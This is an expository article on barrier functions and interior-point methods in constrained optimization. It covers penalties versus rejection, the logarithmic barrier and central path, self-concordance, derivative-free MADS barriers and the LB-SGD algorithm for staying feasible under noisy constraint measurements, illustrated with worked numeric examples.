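# Barrier functions and interior-point methods: enforcing constraints between penalties and outright rejection

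## Three ways to make an optimizer respect a limit

A barrier function is a term added to an optimizer's objective that grows without bound as a candidate solution nears the edge of the permitted region. Interior-point methods use such terms to search from inside the region. Both belong to constrained optimization, the mathematics of finding the best option among those that meet stated limits. Researchers have since applied the idea to robot control, reinforcement learning and the training of language models.

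There are roughly three ways to make an optimizer respect a limit. A penalty allows violations but worsens the objective value of points that violate the limit. Rejection discards every candidate that violates the limit, whatever its objective value. A barrier worsens the objective value of feasible points more the closer they are to the limit. *Penalty and Barrier Methods for Constrained Optimization* (Freund, 2004) distinguishes penalties from barriers by where the search may go. A penalty method can search the whole space, while a barrier method assumes a starting point in the interior of the feasible region.

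A constrained problem has an objective f(x) to minimize or maximize and one or more constraints, usually written g(x) ≤ 0. Points that meet every constraint are feasible and make up the feasible set. The margin of a constraint is −g(x), the distance left before the limit in the constraint's own units. It is zero on the boundary and negative outside. A point with a positive margin on every inequality is strictly feasible. A constraint with zero margin at the optimum is active. Each constraint also has a multiplier λ, the rate at which the best objective value would improve if the limit were loosened slightly. Slightly loosening a constraint that is not active changes nothing, so its multiplier is zero.

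### One variable and one limit

The simplest example with all these parts is to maximize x subject to x ≤ 1. The objective keeps increasing as x grows, so the solution is x = 1 and the constraint is active. Raising the limit to 1.1 would raise the best value by 0.1, so λ = 1. Because this is a maximization problem, penalties and barriers are subtracted from the objective.

| Method | Function to maximize | Where x settles |
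|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty | x − (ρ/2)·max(0, x − 1)² | 1 + 1/ρ, outside |
| Absolute-value penalty | x − w·max(0, x − 1) | exactly 1 if w > 1; nowhere if w < 1 |
| Rejection | x if x ≤ 1, otherwise −∞ | at 1 or just short of it, by trial and error |
| Logarithmic barrier | x + η log(1 − x) | 1 − η, inside |

Under the quadratic penalty, the slope above the limit is 1 − ρ(x − 1), which reaches zero at 1 + 1/ρ. The penalty has zero slope at the limit itself, so it doesn't oppose the objective until x has passed the limit. With ρ = 10, x settles at 1.1, and with ρ = 100 at 1.01; no finite ρ brings it to 1. A textbook chapter, *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, shows that the minimizer of a quadratic penalty function generally differs from the true solution for every positive weight. Raising the weight also means gradient ascent needs smaller steps. The curvature above the limit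 is ρ, so a step size above 2/ρ overshoots the resting point by more than the starting distance from it. A weight that is too low can be worse. In the chapter's example, minimizing −5x₁² + x₂² subject to x₁ = 1 has one solution, but the penalized function decreases without bound for any weight below 10.

The absolute-value penalty has a kink at the limit instead of a flat spot. Its slope beyond 1 is 1 − w. If w exceeds 1, moving past the limit lowers the penalized value, so x stops exactly at 1. If w is below 1, the gain always exceeds the penalty and x grows without bound. (At w = 1 all points from 1 upward tie.) A penalty that gives the exact solution at a finite weight is called an exact penalty. Freund proves that in convex problems, under standard conditions, any weight above the largest multiplier is enough. In this example, when w ≥ 1, the penalized value x − w·max(0, x − 1) can never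 exceed x − (x − 1), which equals 1, and x = 1 attains it. However, methods that rely on smooth slopes have trouble at the kink, and choosing w requires knowing roughly how large λ is.

With the logarithmic barrier, the slope is 1 − η/(1 − x). The second term resists the objective. It is small far from the limit and balances the objective where the margin, 1 − x, equals η. A barrier weight of 0.1 therefore gives x = 0.9, and a weight of 0.01 gives x = 0.99. The path traced by these resting points as η shrinks is called the central path. Both smooth methods also yield the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is 1 here. It equals ρ times the violation at the quadratic penalty's resting point and η divided by the margin at the barrier's.

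*Convex Optimization*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, starts with a function that is zero when a constraint holds and infinite when it fails, then uses the logarithm as a smooth approximation that improves as η falls. On this view, a barrier is a form of rejection with a slope the optimizer can follow, though the optimizer stops slightly short of the limit as a result.

### The extreme barrier is rejection

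"Barrier" has a second meaning in derivative-free optimization, which deals with problems where a computer code, often a slow simulation, returns values but no slopes. *Mesh Adaptive Direct Search Algorithms for Constrained Optimization* (2004), by Charles Audet and John Dennis, introduced a family of search algorithms that handle constraints with an "extreme barrier". They set the objective to infinity at every infeasible point and then proceed as if there were no constraints, which amounts to rejecting those points. At a margin of 0.001, the objective is the same as it would be without any limit, so its value gives no sign that the limit is near.

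Such a search can still work because it only compares values and doesn't need a slope. Suppose it tries steps of 0.3 on the example, starting from 0. It accepts 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 but rejects 1.2. It halves the step and rejects 1.05, then halves it again and accepts 0.975. By shrinking the step after each rejection, it approaches 1 from inside the limit.

The lack of a slope is a bigger problem with two variables. Suppose the objective to maximize is 2x₁ + x₂, the limits are x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0, and the search is at (0, 1). If it tries only the four compass directions, two of them cross the limit and the other two lower the objective, however short the step. The search is stuck at a value of 1, although moving along the boundary to (1, 0) would give 2. Audet and Dennis addressed this by generating search directions that come to fill the whole space as the search continues, whereas older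 pattern searches used a finite set. With a logarithmic barrier on x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, the combined slope of the objective and barrier at a margin of η/1.5 is (0.5, −0.5), which points along the boundary toward the better corner.

Rejection fails when the search starts outside the feasible set. At x = 3 in the one-variable problem, it rejects 2.9 and 3.1 alike, so comparing them doesn't show which way the feasible set lies. Audet and Dennis's later *progressive barrier*, from *A MADS Algorithm with a Progressive Barrier for Derivative-Free Nonlinear Programming* (2007), adds up the violations and discards only the points whose total exceeds a threshold, which the algorithm lowers as it runs. If the total is the squared violation, a threshold of 0.04 admits x up to 1.2, and 0.0025 admits x up to 1.05. Audet, Denorme and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive direct search algorithms with relaxable and quantifiable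 constraints*, describe a version that keeps two current best points, one feasible and one infeasible, and note that a threshold of zero would bring back the extreme barrier. Despite its name, the progressive barrier is closer to a tightening tolerance than to a logarithmic barrier, because it approaches the feasible set from outside.

Audet, Dennis and Le Digabel (2009), in *Globalization strategies for Mesh Adaptive Direct Search*, compared the two on simulations of a styrene plant, an aircraft design and a set of wells used to contain polluted groundwater. For the styrene plant, the treatment of constraints made almost no difference when the search started from a feasible point. When it started from an infeasible point, they judged the progressive barrier best because it could cross the forbidden region to a better solution on the far side. But over many repeated runs, the best solutions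 hardly differed. The evidence is modest, since the method's inventors ran the tests and used only three problems, but their explanation for the advantage, that points outside the limit carry information which rejection discards, is plausible.

### Prices that adjust

The exact penalty needs a weight above λ, and nobody knows λ before solving the problem. Primal-dual methods estimate it on the way. They work with the Lagrangian, which for the example is L(x, λ) = x − λ(x − 1), the objective minus the price times the constraint. For a fixed λ this is useless here: below 1 it sends x to plus infinity, above 1 to minus infinity, and at exactly 1 it is flat. So the method moves both quantities in turn,

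x ← x + α(1 − λ),

λ ← max(0, λ + β(x − 1)),

where α and β are step sizes. The price rises while x breaks the limit and falls while x meets it.

If x and λ both start at 0, the price λ stays at zero while x is below 1, so nothing slows x before it crosses the limit. Only then does λ begin to grow. If the two step sizes are equal and very small, the pair (x, λ) from then on traces a circle of radius 1 around the point (1, 1). First, x rises to 2 as λ reaches 1, then falls back to 1 as λ reaches 2. It continues down to 0 and returns to 1 as λ returns to zero, and the cycle repeats. The average of x over a cycle is exactly 1, but x violates the limit for half of the cycle.

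The swings are worst when the objective is linear, since curvature damps them and lets x settle. The first overshoot is harder to remove, because λ rises from zero only when the constraint is violated. Starting with a high λ could help, but that means guessing its value again. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) accordingly classifies dual approaches as infeasible methods, unlike methods that keep every trial point inside the feasible set.

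In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from trial and error which actions earn reward, the thing to optimize is a policy: a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the program observes a state s and takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds costs c₁, c₂ and so on, each with a limit dᵢ. The task is to choose the policy π that maximizes

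J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to Cᵢ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every i.

E is the average over all possible random outcomes, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The margin is dᵢ − Cᵢ(π), which in practice has to be estimated from trial runs.

For a delivery robot, the reward J might count parcels and the cost C collisions, with a limit d of 0.1 collisions per trip. A primal-dual method adjusts the policy to increase J − λC, lets the robot drive, counts the collisions, and changes λ in proportion to C − d. The same lag appears as with the single variable, because λ rises only after the robot has exceeded the collision limit.

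### What a barrier needs

A logarithmic barrier avoids that lag, but it depends on three conditions that penalties can do without.

A logarithmic barrier computes resistance from the remaining distance to the limit, so it can't use a test that returns only yes or no. The 2026 paper on adaptive direct search calls a constraint quantifiable if it returns the size of a violation, and relaxable if the objective still has a usable value outside the limit. A progressive barrier relies on both properties. A logarithmic barrier doesn't need the constraint to be relaxable, since it never evaluates the objective outside the limit, but it does need a numerical distance inside. Constraints in real problems often don't provide one. The styrene simulation has seven constraints that return a number and four that return true or false, and about 14% of trial points violate a hidden constraint, the kind that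 typically shows up only when a simulation crashes. Rejection is the natural way to handle such yes-or-no conditions.

A logarithmic barrier needs a strictly feasible starting point, because the logarithm is undefined at zero and for negative numbers. Boyd and colleagues describe a preliminary search, "phase I", to find one. It adds a variable s, relaxes every constraint to gᵢ(x) ≤ s, and minimizes s from a value large enough that all of them hold. If s can go below zero, the corresponding x is strictly feasible; if its lowest value is above zero, the original constraints cannot all be satisfied. In *A penalty-interior point method combined with MADS*, Audet, Brilli and colleagues (2026) instead apply a logarithmic barrier to the constraints that the starting point strictly satisfies and a quadratic penalty to the rest. Equality constraints always get the penalty, since a condition such as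 x₁ = 1 has no interior to start from. They also point out that a barrier differs slightly from rejection even as the barrier weight goes to zero, because rejection allows a point exactly on the boundary, such as x = 1, and a barrier never does.

Finally, the steps must be short enough not to cross the limit. In the example with η = 0.1, the slope at x = 0.5 is 0.8, so a gradient step of size 1 lands on 1.3, where the barrier is undefined. A program that doesn't check for this may keep running, because the slope formula, 1 − η/(1 − x), still returns a number at 1.3, about 1.33. The barrier term changes sign past the limit, so this slope points further out.

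Usmanova and colleagues prevent the jump by capping each step so that no margin shrinks by more than half. From 0.5, the optimizer can move at most to 0.75, then 0.875, then 0.9375, and it never reaches 1. This cap keeps x within the limit but doesn't make it settle. At 0.9375 the slope is −0.6, so a step size of 1 moves x back to about 0.34. Their algorithm therefore adds a second cap, based on how sharply the barrier curves near the current point, which shortens the steps as x nears the wall. Both caps require bounds on how strongly the constraints can curve, which they assume are known.

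### Iterates and states

"Staying inside" can describe an optimizer's iterates, which are the successive candidate solutions it tries, or the successive states of a moving system, such as a car's position and speed at each moment.

Whether infeasible iterates matter depends on what it takes to evaluate one. In a simulation, a bad candidate wastes computing time. Usmanova and colleagues consider a machine whose settings an engineer tunes while it runs. A single trial above the temperature limit could break the machine, so the engineer needs a method that keeps every trial within the limit, not just the final answer.

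In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), each iterate is a policy, and each policy produces many states. If a delivery robot's limit is an average of 0.1 collisions per trip, a policy that collides on one trip in ten meets it exactly. That policy is feasible even on the trips when the robot collides.

A moving system may also be unable to avoid crossing a limit even while its margin is positive. Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall, travelling towards it at 20 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second each second. It needs 25 metres to stop, so no action can now keep it on the permitted side. A useful condition therefore has to limit how fast the margin shrinks while there is still room to brake. Control barrier functions state such a condition, and safety filters enforce it by correcting actions before the system carries them out.

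## The logarithmic barrier and the path it follows

A logarithmic barrier handles several constraints by adding one logarithm for each. To minimize f(x) subject to g₁(x) ≤ 0, …, gₘ(x) ≤ 0, the optimizer solves the barrier problem

minimize f(x) − η Σᵢ log(−gᵢ(x)).

Each −gᵢ(x) is a margin, and a single barrier weight η scales all the logarithms.

### Multipliers and the cost of staying inside

At the minimizer the combined slope is zero. The slope of −log(−gᵢ(x)) is ∇gᵢ(x) divided by the margin, where ∇ (the gradient) collects the slopes in all the variables. The minimizer therefore satisfies

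∇f(x) + Σᵢ (η/marginᵢ) ∇gᵢ(x) = 0.

The Lagrangian, f(x) + Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ(x), has the slope ∇f(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x). This matches the slope of the barrier objective if λᵢ = η/marginᵢ, which extends the estimate from the one-variable example to every constraint. At the exact solution, the product of multiplier and margin is zero for each constraint, because either the constraint is active and its margin is zero, or loosening it would not improve the optimum and its multiplier is zero. On the central path, the curve of barrier minimizers, that product is η for every constraint.

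These multipliers also limit how much objective value the barrier can cost, provided the problem is convex. That means that f and every gᵢ are straight or curve upward, so that a point with zero slope is a global minimum. Write x(η) for the barrier minimizer. The Lagrangian with multipliers η/marginᵢ has zero slope there, so no other point gives it a lower value. For any feasible point y,

f(y) ≥ f(y) + Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ(y) ≥ f(x(η)) + Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ(x(η)) = f(x(η)) − mη.

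The first inequality holds because every λᵢ is positive and every gᵢ(y) is zero or negative. The final equality holds because each λᵢgᵢ(x(η)) equals −η. So no feasible point can improve on x(η) by more than mη. Computing this bound doesn't require the solution, so it makes a natural stopping rule.

### Four walls

Take the problem of maximizing x₁ + 2x₂ over the unit square, where both variables lie between 0 and 1. The answer is the corner (1, 1), with a value of 3. There are four constraints, and their margins are x₁, 1 − x₁, x₂ and 1 − x₂. Setting the slope to zero in each variable gives

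1 + η/x₁ − η/(1 − x₁) = 0 and 2 + η/x₂ − η/(1 − x₂) = 0.

Both are quadratic equations once the fractions are cleared, and the solutions inside the square are

x₁ = (1 − 2η + √(1 + 4η²))/2 and x₂ = (1 − η + √(1 + η²))/2.

| η | x(η) | Value | Loss | Bound, 4η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.512, 0.525) | 1.562 | 1.438 | 40 |
| 1 | (0.618, 0.707) | 2.032 | 0.968 | 4 |
| 0.1 | (0.910, 0.952) | 2.815 | 0.185 | 0.4 |
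| 0.01 | (0.990, 0.995) | 2.980 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | (0.9990, 0.9995) | 2.998 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

When η is very large, the objective hardly matters, and the path begins near the analytic centre, (0.5, 0.5), where the barrier alone is lowest. The path leaves this point in the direction of the objective, (1, 2), then bends toward the corner.

Boyd and colleagues compare the barrier to a field of forces, in which each flat wall pushes with a strength inversely proportional to its distance. At η = 0.1, the right-hand wall is 0.090 away and pushes back with a force of 1.11, while the left-hand wall is 0.910 away and pushes forward with a force of 0.11. The difference, 1, equals the pull of the objective on x₁. These forces are the estimated multipliers, whose true values are 1 for the right-hand wall and 0 for the left-hand wall. At η = 0.01, the estimates improve to 1.01 and 0.01.

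The bound is about twice the true loss at small η because it adds η for each of the four walls, although only two are active at the corner. It is still useful. When an optimizer has reached 2.815 at η = 0.1, the bound implies that the best possible value is no more than 3.215.

### Following the path

It may seem simpler to set η to 0.001 at once and solve a single barrier problem. The difficulty is that the barrier then stays almost flat until x is very near a wall, where it rises abruptly. Path-following methods instead begin with a larger η, find the minimizer, reduce η a little and start again from the point they have just found. In the version that Boyd and colleagues present, the program repeats these steps:

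1. Minimize the barrier objective for the current η, starting from the current x.
2. Stop if mη is below the tolerance.
3. Divide η by a fixed factor, typically 10 or 20, and return to step 1.

With a tolerance of 0.01 and a factor of 10, the unit-square problem needs three reductions from η = 1. The bound falls from 4 to 0.4, 0.04 and 0.004, and the program stops at (0.9990, 0.9995).

Step 1 usually uses Newton's method, which fits a quadratic to the barrier objective, matching its slope and curvature at the current point, and moves to the quadratic's minimum. In one variable, the step is minus the slope divided by the curvature. The two coordinates of the unit square don't interact, so we can look at x₁ alone. Suppose x₁ is at 0.910, the minimizer for η = 0.1, and the program cuts η by a fifth, to 0.08. The slope becomes −0.2 and the curvature 9.95, so the Newton step is 0.020. This moves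 x₁ to 0.930, close to the new minimizer at 0.926.

A tenfold cut is harder. At η = 0.01 the slope at 0.910 is −0.9 and the curvature is only 1.24, because the smaller η has weakened the barrier there. The Newton step is 0.72 and lands on 1.63, outside the square. A program has to check for this and shorten the step. Halving the step four times moves the landing point to 0.955, which is inside the square and lowers the barrier objective, and Newton's method continues from there. Larger cuts in η therefore mean fewer barrier problems, but each takes more Newton steps.

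As long as the program tests each step in this way, the iterates stay strictly feasible. This is because, as Nemirovski (1996) explains in *Interior Point Polynomial Time Methods in Convex Programming*, any method that lowers the barrier objective at every step automatically stays away from the boundary, where the objective is infinite. The barrier problem is formally constrained, but an algorithm for unconstrained minimization can solve it.

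### Getting onto the path

The barrier method needs a strictly feasible starting point. When none is known, the phase I search introduced earlier minimizes an upper bound s on the constraint values. From any x, setting s to 1 plus the largest gᵢ(x) makes the relaxed problem strictly feasible, so the barrier method can solve phase I itself. For the unit square and a first guess of (3, 0.5), the largest violation is 2, so s starts at 3. The minimum of s is −0.5, at the centre of the square, but the search can stop as soon as s is negative.

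Phase I takes longer when the feasible set is thin. Boyd and colleagues varied a system of linear inequalities from comfortably feasible to clearly infeasible and found that the number of Newton steps grew roughly with the logarithm of one over the distance from the borderline. For systems with no solution, another version of phase I minimizes the sum of the violations instead of the largest violation. In their example of 100 inequalities that cannot all hold, minimizing the largest violation satisfied 39 of them, and minimizing the sum satisfied 79.

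A strictly feasible point may still be far from the central path. Farina (2025), in *Central path and interior-point methods*, describes a way to reach the path from any such point. There is always an artificial linear objective whose gradient exactly cancels the barrier's gradient at the point, so the point lies on the central path of the artificial problem. The algorithm follows that path backwards, reducing the weight of the artificial objective until the current point is close to the analytic centre, and then starts on the real objective.

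### Why the 1960s method needed a 1980s theory

Most of this procedure dates from the 1950s and 1960s. Ragnar Frisch, a Norwegian economist, proposed a logarithmic barrier in 1955. Charles Carroll used the reciprocal of the margin in 1961, and Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick's 1968 book set out the general theory of following the minimizers as the barrier weight shrinks. Margaret Wright (2005) writes in *The interior-point revolution in optimization* that barrier methods were widely used in the 1960s for problems with nonlinear constraints, then almost disappeared in the 1970s as newer methods seemed more efficient.

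Few people considered barriers for linear programs, problems in which the objective and all constraints are straight-line functions. The usual choice was the simplex method, which moves along the edges of the feasible set from corner to corner. It is fast in practice, but Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that, under its original rule for choosing moves, the number of moves can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar announced an algorithm that moved through the interior and was guaranteed to run in polynomial time, meaning that the amount of arithmetic grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Other researchers soon related its search direction to a logarithmic barrier.

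Nemirovski attributes the excitement over Karmarkar's algorithm to the combination of a polynomial guarantee and the claim that it was far faster than simplex on real problems. The guarantee alone would not have caused such a stir, since the ellipsoid method had offered one in 1979 and was slow in practice. Stephen Wright (2025), in *Optimization in Theory and Practice*, writes that the early claims of competitive speed did not hold up. They still set off a decade of work that produced good interior-point codes, and the competition led to much better simplex codes too.

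The old barrier method had lacked a usable bound on the number of Newton steps. Newton's method works well where curvature changes little over the length of a step, but near the boundary it changes rapidly. The curvature of −log(margin) is 1/margin², which is 4 at a margin of 0.5 and a million at 0.001. As Nemirovski explains, the guarantees in classical theorems depended on how strongly the curvature varied over ordinary distances. Since the minimizers approach the boundary as η shrinks, those guarantees became weaker at every stage, and none ensured that a fixed number of steps would gain another digit of accuracy.

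In the late 1980s, James Renegar and Clovis Gonzaga showed that, for linear programs with the logarithmic barrier, the decline was an artefact of the analysis. Yurii Nesterov then identified the two properties of the logarithm that their result depended on, and his 1994 book with Arkadi Nemirovski extended the theory to convex problems in general.

### Self-concordance and the step count

One of those properties is self-concordance. Along any straight line through the interior, a self-concordant barrier F satisfies

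|F‴| ≤ 2(F″)^(3/2),

where F″ is the curvature and F‴ its rate of change. Put plainly, the curvature may change quickly near a wall, but only in proportion to how close the wall is. For −log(margin), halving the margin multiplies the curvature by four, whether the margin goes from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.001 to 0.0005. A program that measures its steps as fractions of the margin meets the same function at every distance. The logarithm satisfies the condition exactly, since F″ is 1/margin² and F‴ has size 2/margin³.

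This also gives a simple test for a safe step. In the unit square, we divide the change in each of the four margins by the margin itself, square the results and add them. If the sum is below 1, no margin can shrink by its full amount, so the step cannot leave the square.

The other property bounds the slope by the curvature, requiring (F′)² ≤ νF″ for some finite number ν, called the barrier parameter. A single logarithm has ν = 1, and m logarithms together have ν = m. TTIC's lecture notes *Self-Concordant Barriers and Primal Interior-Point Methods* (2026) prove that the loss on the central path is at most νη for any barrier with both properties, which gives the mη bound again. Carroll's reciprocal barrier, 1/margin, lacks the second property because its squared slope divided by its curvature is 1/(2·margin), which grows without limit as the margin goes to zero. It does keep the optimizer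 inside the feasible region, and the 1960s literature contained no theoretical reason to prefer the logarithm.

With a finite ν, a program can reduce η by a fraction of about 1/√ν and bring x almost back onto the path with a single Newton step, because the reduction moves the target only a short distance relative to the local curvature. Farina proves that increasing 1/η by a factor of 1 + 1/(8√ν) is always safe. For four constraints, that is an increase of 6.25% per step, and halving η takes 12 steps. For 400 constraints, it is 0.625% and halving takes 112 steps, so a hundred times as many constraints requires about ten times as many steps. Since the loss is at most mη, reaching a loss of ε requires a number of halvings proportional to log(1/ε), up to terms that depend on m and the starting η. The total number of Newton steps is therefore of order √m·log(1/ε).

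For a start near the central path at η₁, Farina's full bound on the number of Newton steps is 10√m·ln(6mη₁/(5ε)), rounded up. This is 124 steps for the unit square with η₁ = 1 and ε = 0.01, and 1,861 steps for 100 constraints with the same η₁ and ε = 10⁻⁶. Boyd and colleagues solved a linear program with 100 inequalities and 50 variables from the same starting weight to the same tolerance as in the second case. They used much larger cuts in η and needed only tens of steps. On random linear programs with between 10 and 1,000 constraints, the number of steps rose only slowly and stayed below about 35.

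The small reductions in η are there for the proof, and commercial solvers don't use them. Stephen Wright notes that the fastest practical methods most resemble a family with a worse theoretical bound than √m. The √m bound is useful because, for any fixed accuracy, it rules out the kind of exponential slowdown Klee and Minty found. But the accuracy term matters. *Interior point methods are not worse than simplex* (2025) cites linear programs whose central paths take exponentially many straight segments to follow to the end.

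The guarantee on the number of steps also applies only to problems with a self-concordant barrier. The sum of logarithms is self-concordant for linear and convex quadratic constraints. Other convex constraints may need rewriting or a different barrier. Without self-concordance, the barrier method may still work well, but this guarantee no longer applies.

### Interior-point solvers that start outside

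The term "interior-point method" comes from Karmarkar's algorithm, whose iterates are all strictly feasible. Many modern interior-point solvers don't share that property. Nearly all interior-point software for linear programming follows an approach that Sanjay Mehrotra published in 1992, which lets iterates violate some of the original constraints until late in the run.

It is a primal-dual interior-point method, which means that it updates x and the multipliers together with Newton steps. (The reinforcement-learning methods called primal-dual adjust a price after each violation, which is a different procedure.) The solver first gives each inequality a slack variable sᵢ, and turns gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 into gᵢ(x) + sᵢ = 0 with sᵢ > 0. It then applies Newton's method to three sets of equations:

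∇f(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x) = 0, gᵢ(x) + sᵢ = 0, λᵢsᵢ = η.

If all of them hold, x is on the central path and sᵢ is the margin. During the run, the solver enforces only that every sᵢ and λᵢ stay positive. The barrier acts on the slack, which may not equal the margin yet.

For the constraint x ≤ 1, the solver can start at x = 3 with s = 1, so the equation x + s = 1 is off by 3. A full Newton step would correct this linear equation exactly, but the solver often has to shorten the step to keep s and λ positive. A 90% step leaves 10% of the error, so x + s = 1.3. If s is 0.1, x is 1.2 and still violates the constraint, although s has been positive throughout.

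Starting from an infeasible point saves the solver a separate phase I, and does no harm in a planning problem solved on a computer, where only the final answer matters. But if the user stops the run early, a solver of Mehrotra's type may return a point that violates the constraints, while a barrier method with a feasible start can stop at any iteration and return a usable point. A solver of Mehrotra's type would also be unsuitable for tuning a machine that one bad setting could break.

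### Regions the barrier cannot leave

A convex feasible set is always in one piece, but a nonconvex one can have several. Suppose we minimize (x − 2)² subject to x² ≥ 1. The feasible points are x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1, and the minimum is 0, at x = 2. If the search starts at −2, the barrier term −η log(x² − 1) keeps it in the left piece by growing to infinity as x approaches −1. At η = 0.1 the search settles at −1.017, where the objective is about 9.1, and reducing η only moves it closer to −1. The mη bound, which would limit the loss to 0.1, fails here because its proof requires a convex problem.

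A quadratic penalty, (ρ/2)·max(0, 1 − x²)², lets the search cross the gap only if the weight ρ is low enough. With ρ = 5, the pull toward 2 exceeds the penalty's resistance everywhere between −1 and 1, and descent in small steps reaches the solution. With ρ = 10, it gets stuck at about −0.81. Methods that start with a low weight and raise it later have the best chance of crossing. The progressive barrier had an advantage on the styrene problem for the same reason when the search began outside the feasible set.

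The barrier also relies on small steps to confine the search. A single step from −1.5 to 2 lands on a feasible point with a lower barrier objective, so a program that checks only the endpoint would accept it. The jump happens to help in this example, but a physical system that has to move through the values in between would violate the constraint without the check detecting it.

### Sets with no interior

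Slater's condition requires at least one strictly feasible point. An equation such as x₁ = 1 fails this condition when written as two inequalities. The solution for linear equations is to leave them out of the barrier and restrict the Newton steps to directions that preserve them. Boyd and colleagues treat them this way throughout.

The problem is harder to spot when ordinary inequalities combine to leave no interior. For example, only (0.5, 0.5) satisfies all three of the constraints x₁ ≥ 0.5, x₂ ≥ 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Adding the three phase I constraints gives 0 ≤ 3s, so the lowest possible s is zero. Phase I can then neither produce a strictly feasible point nor prove the constraints contradictory, and in floating-point arithmetic a tiny error can make it report either result. Loosening each limit by 0.001 restores an interior, but the barrier method then solves a slightly different problem,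 and its strictly feasible answer may violate the original limits.

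## Staying feasible when the constraints are only measured with noise

The barrier method in the last section computes every constraint exactly from a formula. An engineer tuning a machine has no formula for its temperature, so she has to run the machine at a chosen setting and read a thermometer. Two readings at the same setting may differ. The constraint g(x) is then an unknown function, and she has to estimate the margin from noisy samples of it.

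An engineer who can only measure a constraint with noise can't check whether its barrier is self-concordant, because that depends on how fast the barrier's curvature changes, which she can't determine without knowing the constraint. Usmanova and colleagues therefore use plain logarithms and give up the guarantee on the number of Newton steps. The engineer also can't test a step before taking it, because she can only evaluate a machine setting by running the machine at that setting.

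### A noisy number in the denominator

Each constraint adds a term η∇g/margin to the gradient of the barrier objective, which pushes the optimizer away from the limit. Suppose η is 0.01, the true margin is 0.10 and the constraint's gradient is 1. The push should be 0.1, but the optimizer computes it from an estimated margin.

| Estimated margin | Push away from the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.067 |
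| 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 10 |
| −0.02 | −0.5 |

An estimate of −0.02 reverses the push, so the barrier drives the optimizer toward the limit with five times the correct strength. Smaller errors also do harm, because their effects don't cancel. The estimates 0.05 and 0.15 average to the true margin, but their pushes average 0.133, a third too much. The estimated push is therefore biased even when the thermometer is unbiased. It also has heavy tails, meaning extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, because any estimate close to zero produces a huge push in one direction or the other. If the noise in the margin is Gaussian, the push doesn't have a well-defined mean.

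The remedy is to average n readings before dividing, which reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √n. If a single reading has a standard deviation of 0.05, about 2% of readings at a true margin of 0.10 will be negative. Averaging 25 readings reduces the standard deviation σ to 0.01, which makes a negative average extremely unlikely. The typical error in the push is then about ησ/margin², or 0.01.

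When the margin is 0.01, keeping the error at 0.01 requires σ to be 0.0001, which takes 250,000 readings. The number of readings grows with the inverse fourth power of the margin, so getting ten times closer to the limit takes 10,000 times as many.

In their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues also substitute a small positive number a for any estimated margin below a. With a = 0.01, the estimate of −0.02 produces a push of 1 instead of −0.5, which is in the right direction but ten times too strong.

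### How LB-SGD takes a step

The algorithm of Usmanova and colleagues, LB-SGD, applies stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent with slopes estimated from samples) to the logarithmic barrier. It keeps η fixed during a run and repeats these steps:

1. Measure the value and gradient of the objective and of every constraint n times at the current point, and average the results.
2. Estimate the barrier gradient by dividing each averaged constraint gradient by its averaged margin.
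3. Compute a lower confidence bound on each margin and an upper confidence bound on how fast each constraint changes along the proposed direction.
4. Use these pessimistic bounds to apply the two caps described earlier, the half-margin rule and the cap based on the barrier's curvature.
5. Take the step.

The lower confidence bound is the averaged margin minus σ√ln(1/δ), where δ is the accepted probability of error. For a constraint with lower bound a, slope at most θ along the step and curvature at most M, the half-margin rule limits the distance moved to

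a / (2θ + √(aM)).

With an averaged margin of 0.10, σ = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, the lower bound on the true margin is 0.066. If θ is 1 and M is 2, the optimizer may move at most 0.028, which raises the constraint by at most 0.029, less than half of the lower bound. If the true margin was 0.10, at least 0.071 remains.

The step length alone keeps the iterates feasible. The proof holds for any direction, even one in which noise has reversed the barrier's push away from the limit. LB-SGD uses the barrier to keep the margin from shrinking so far that progress slows or stops. Without that push, the margin could halve repeatedly. Ten halvings would reduce 0.10 to about 0.0001, where the safe steps are tiny and the optimizer needs an enormous number of readings. If a lower confidence bound reaches zero, no step is safe and the algorithm stalls.

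Feasibility holds only with high probability, because any of the confidence bounds can fail. With m constraints and T steps, the total chance of failure is at most mTδ. For one constraint and 1,000 steps, δ = 0.00001 limits it to 1%. Longer runs require a smaller δ, but this widens the subtracted allowance only slightly, since the allowance depends on δ only through √ln(1/δ). In the example, a hundred times as many steps would widen it from 0.034 to 0.040.

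When the engineer can measure only values, LB-SGD estimates gradients by comparing readings at the current point with readings a short distance ν away, in random directions. These probes also run on the real machine, so ν must be limited, as the steps are. Usmanova and colleagues draw the probes from a sphere of radius ν because the more common Gaussian sampling could occasionally place one far outside the feasible set. However, a small ν amplifies the noise. If readings have a standard deviation of 0.001 and ν is 0.01, the slope estimated from two readings has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

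### What the engineer must know in advance

LB-SGD doesn't need the constraint functions, but it needs bounds on their steepness and curvature. Setting the curvature bound M too high makes the steps needlessly short, while setting it too low can void the guarantee. Suppose the constraint is flat at the current point, so θ is zero, and the lower confidence bound on its margin is again 0.066. With M = 2, the half-margin rule permits a move of 0.18. If the true curvature is 20, that move could raise the constraint by 0.33, more than three times the true margin of 0.10. Readings taken at the current point would not reveal the mistake.

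Like any logarithmic barrier, the algorithm needs a strictly feasible start. It also assumes a bounded feasible set.

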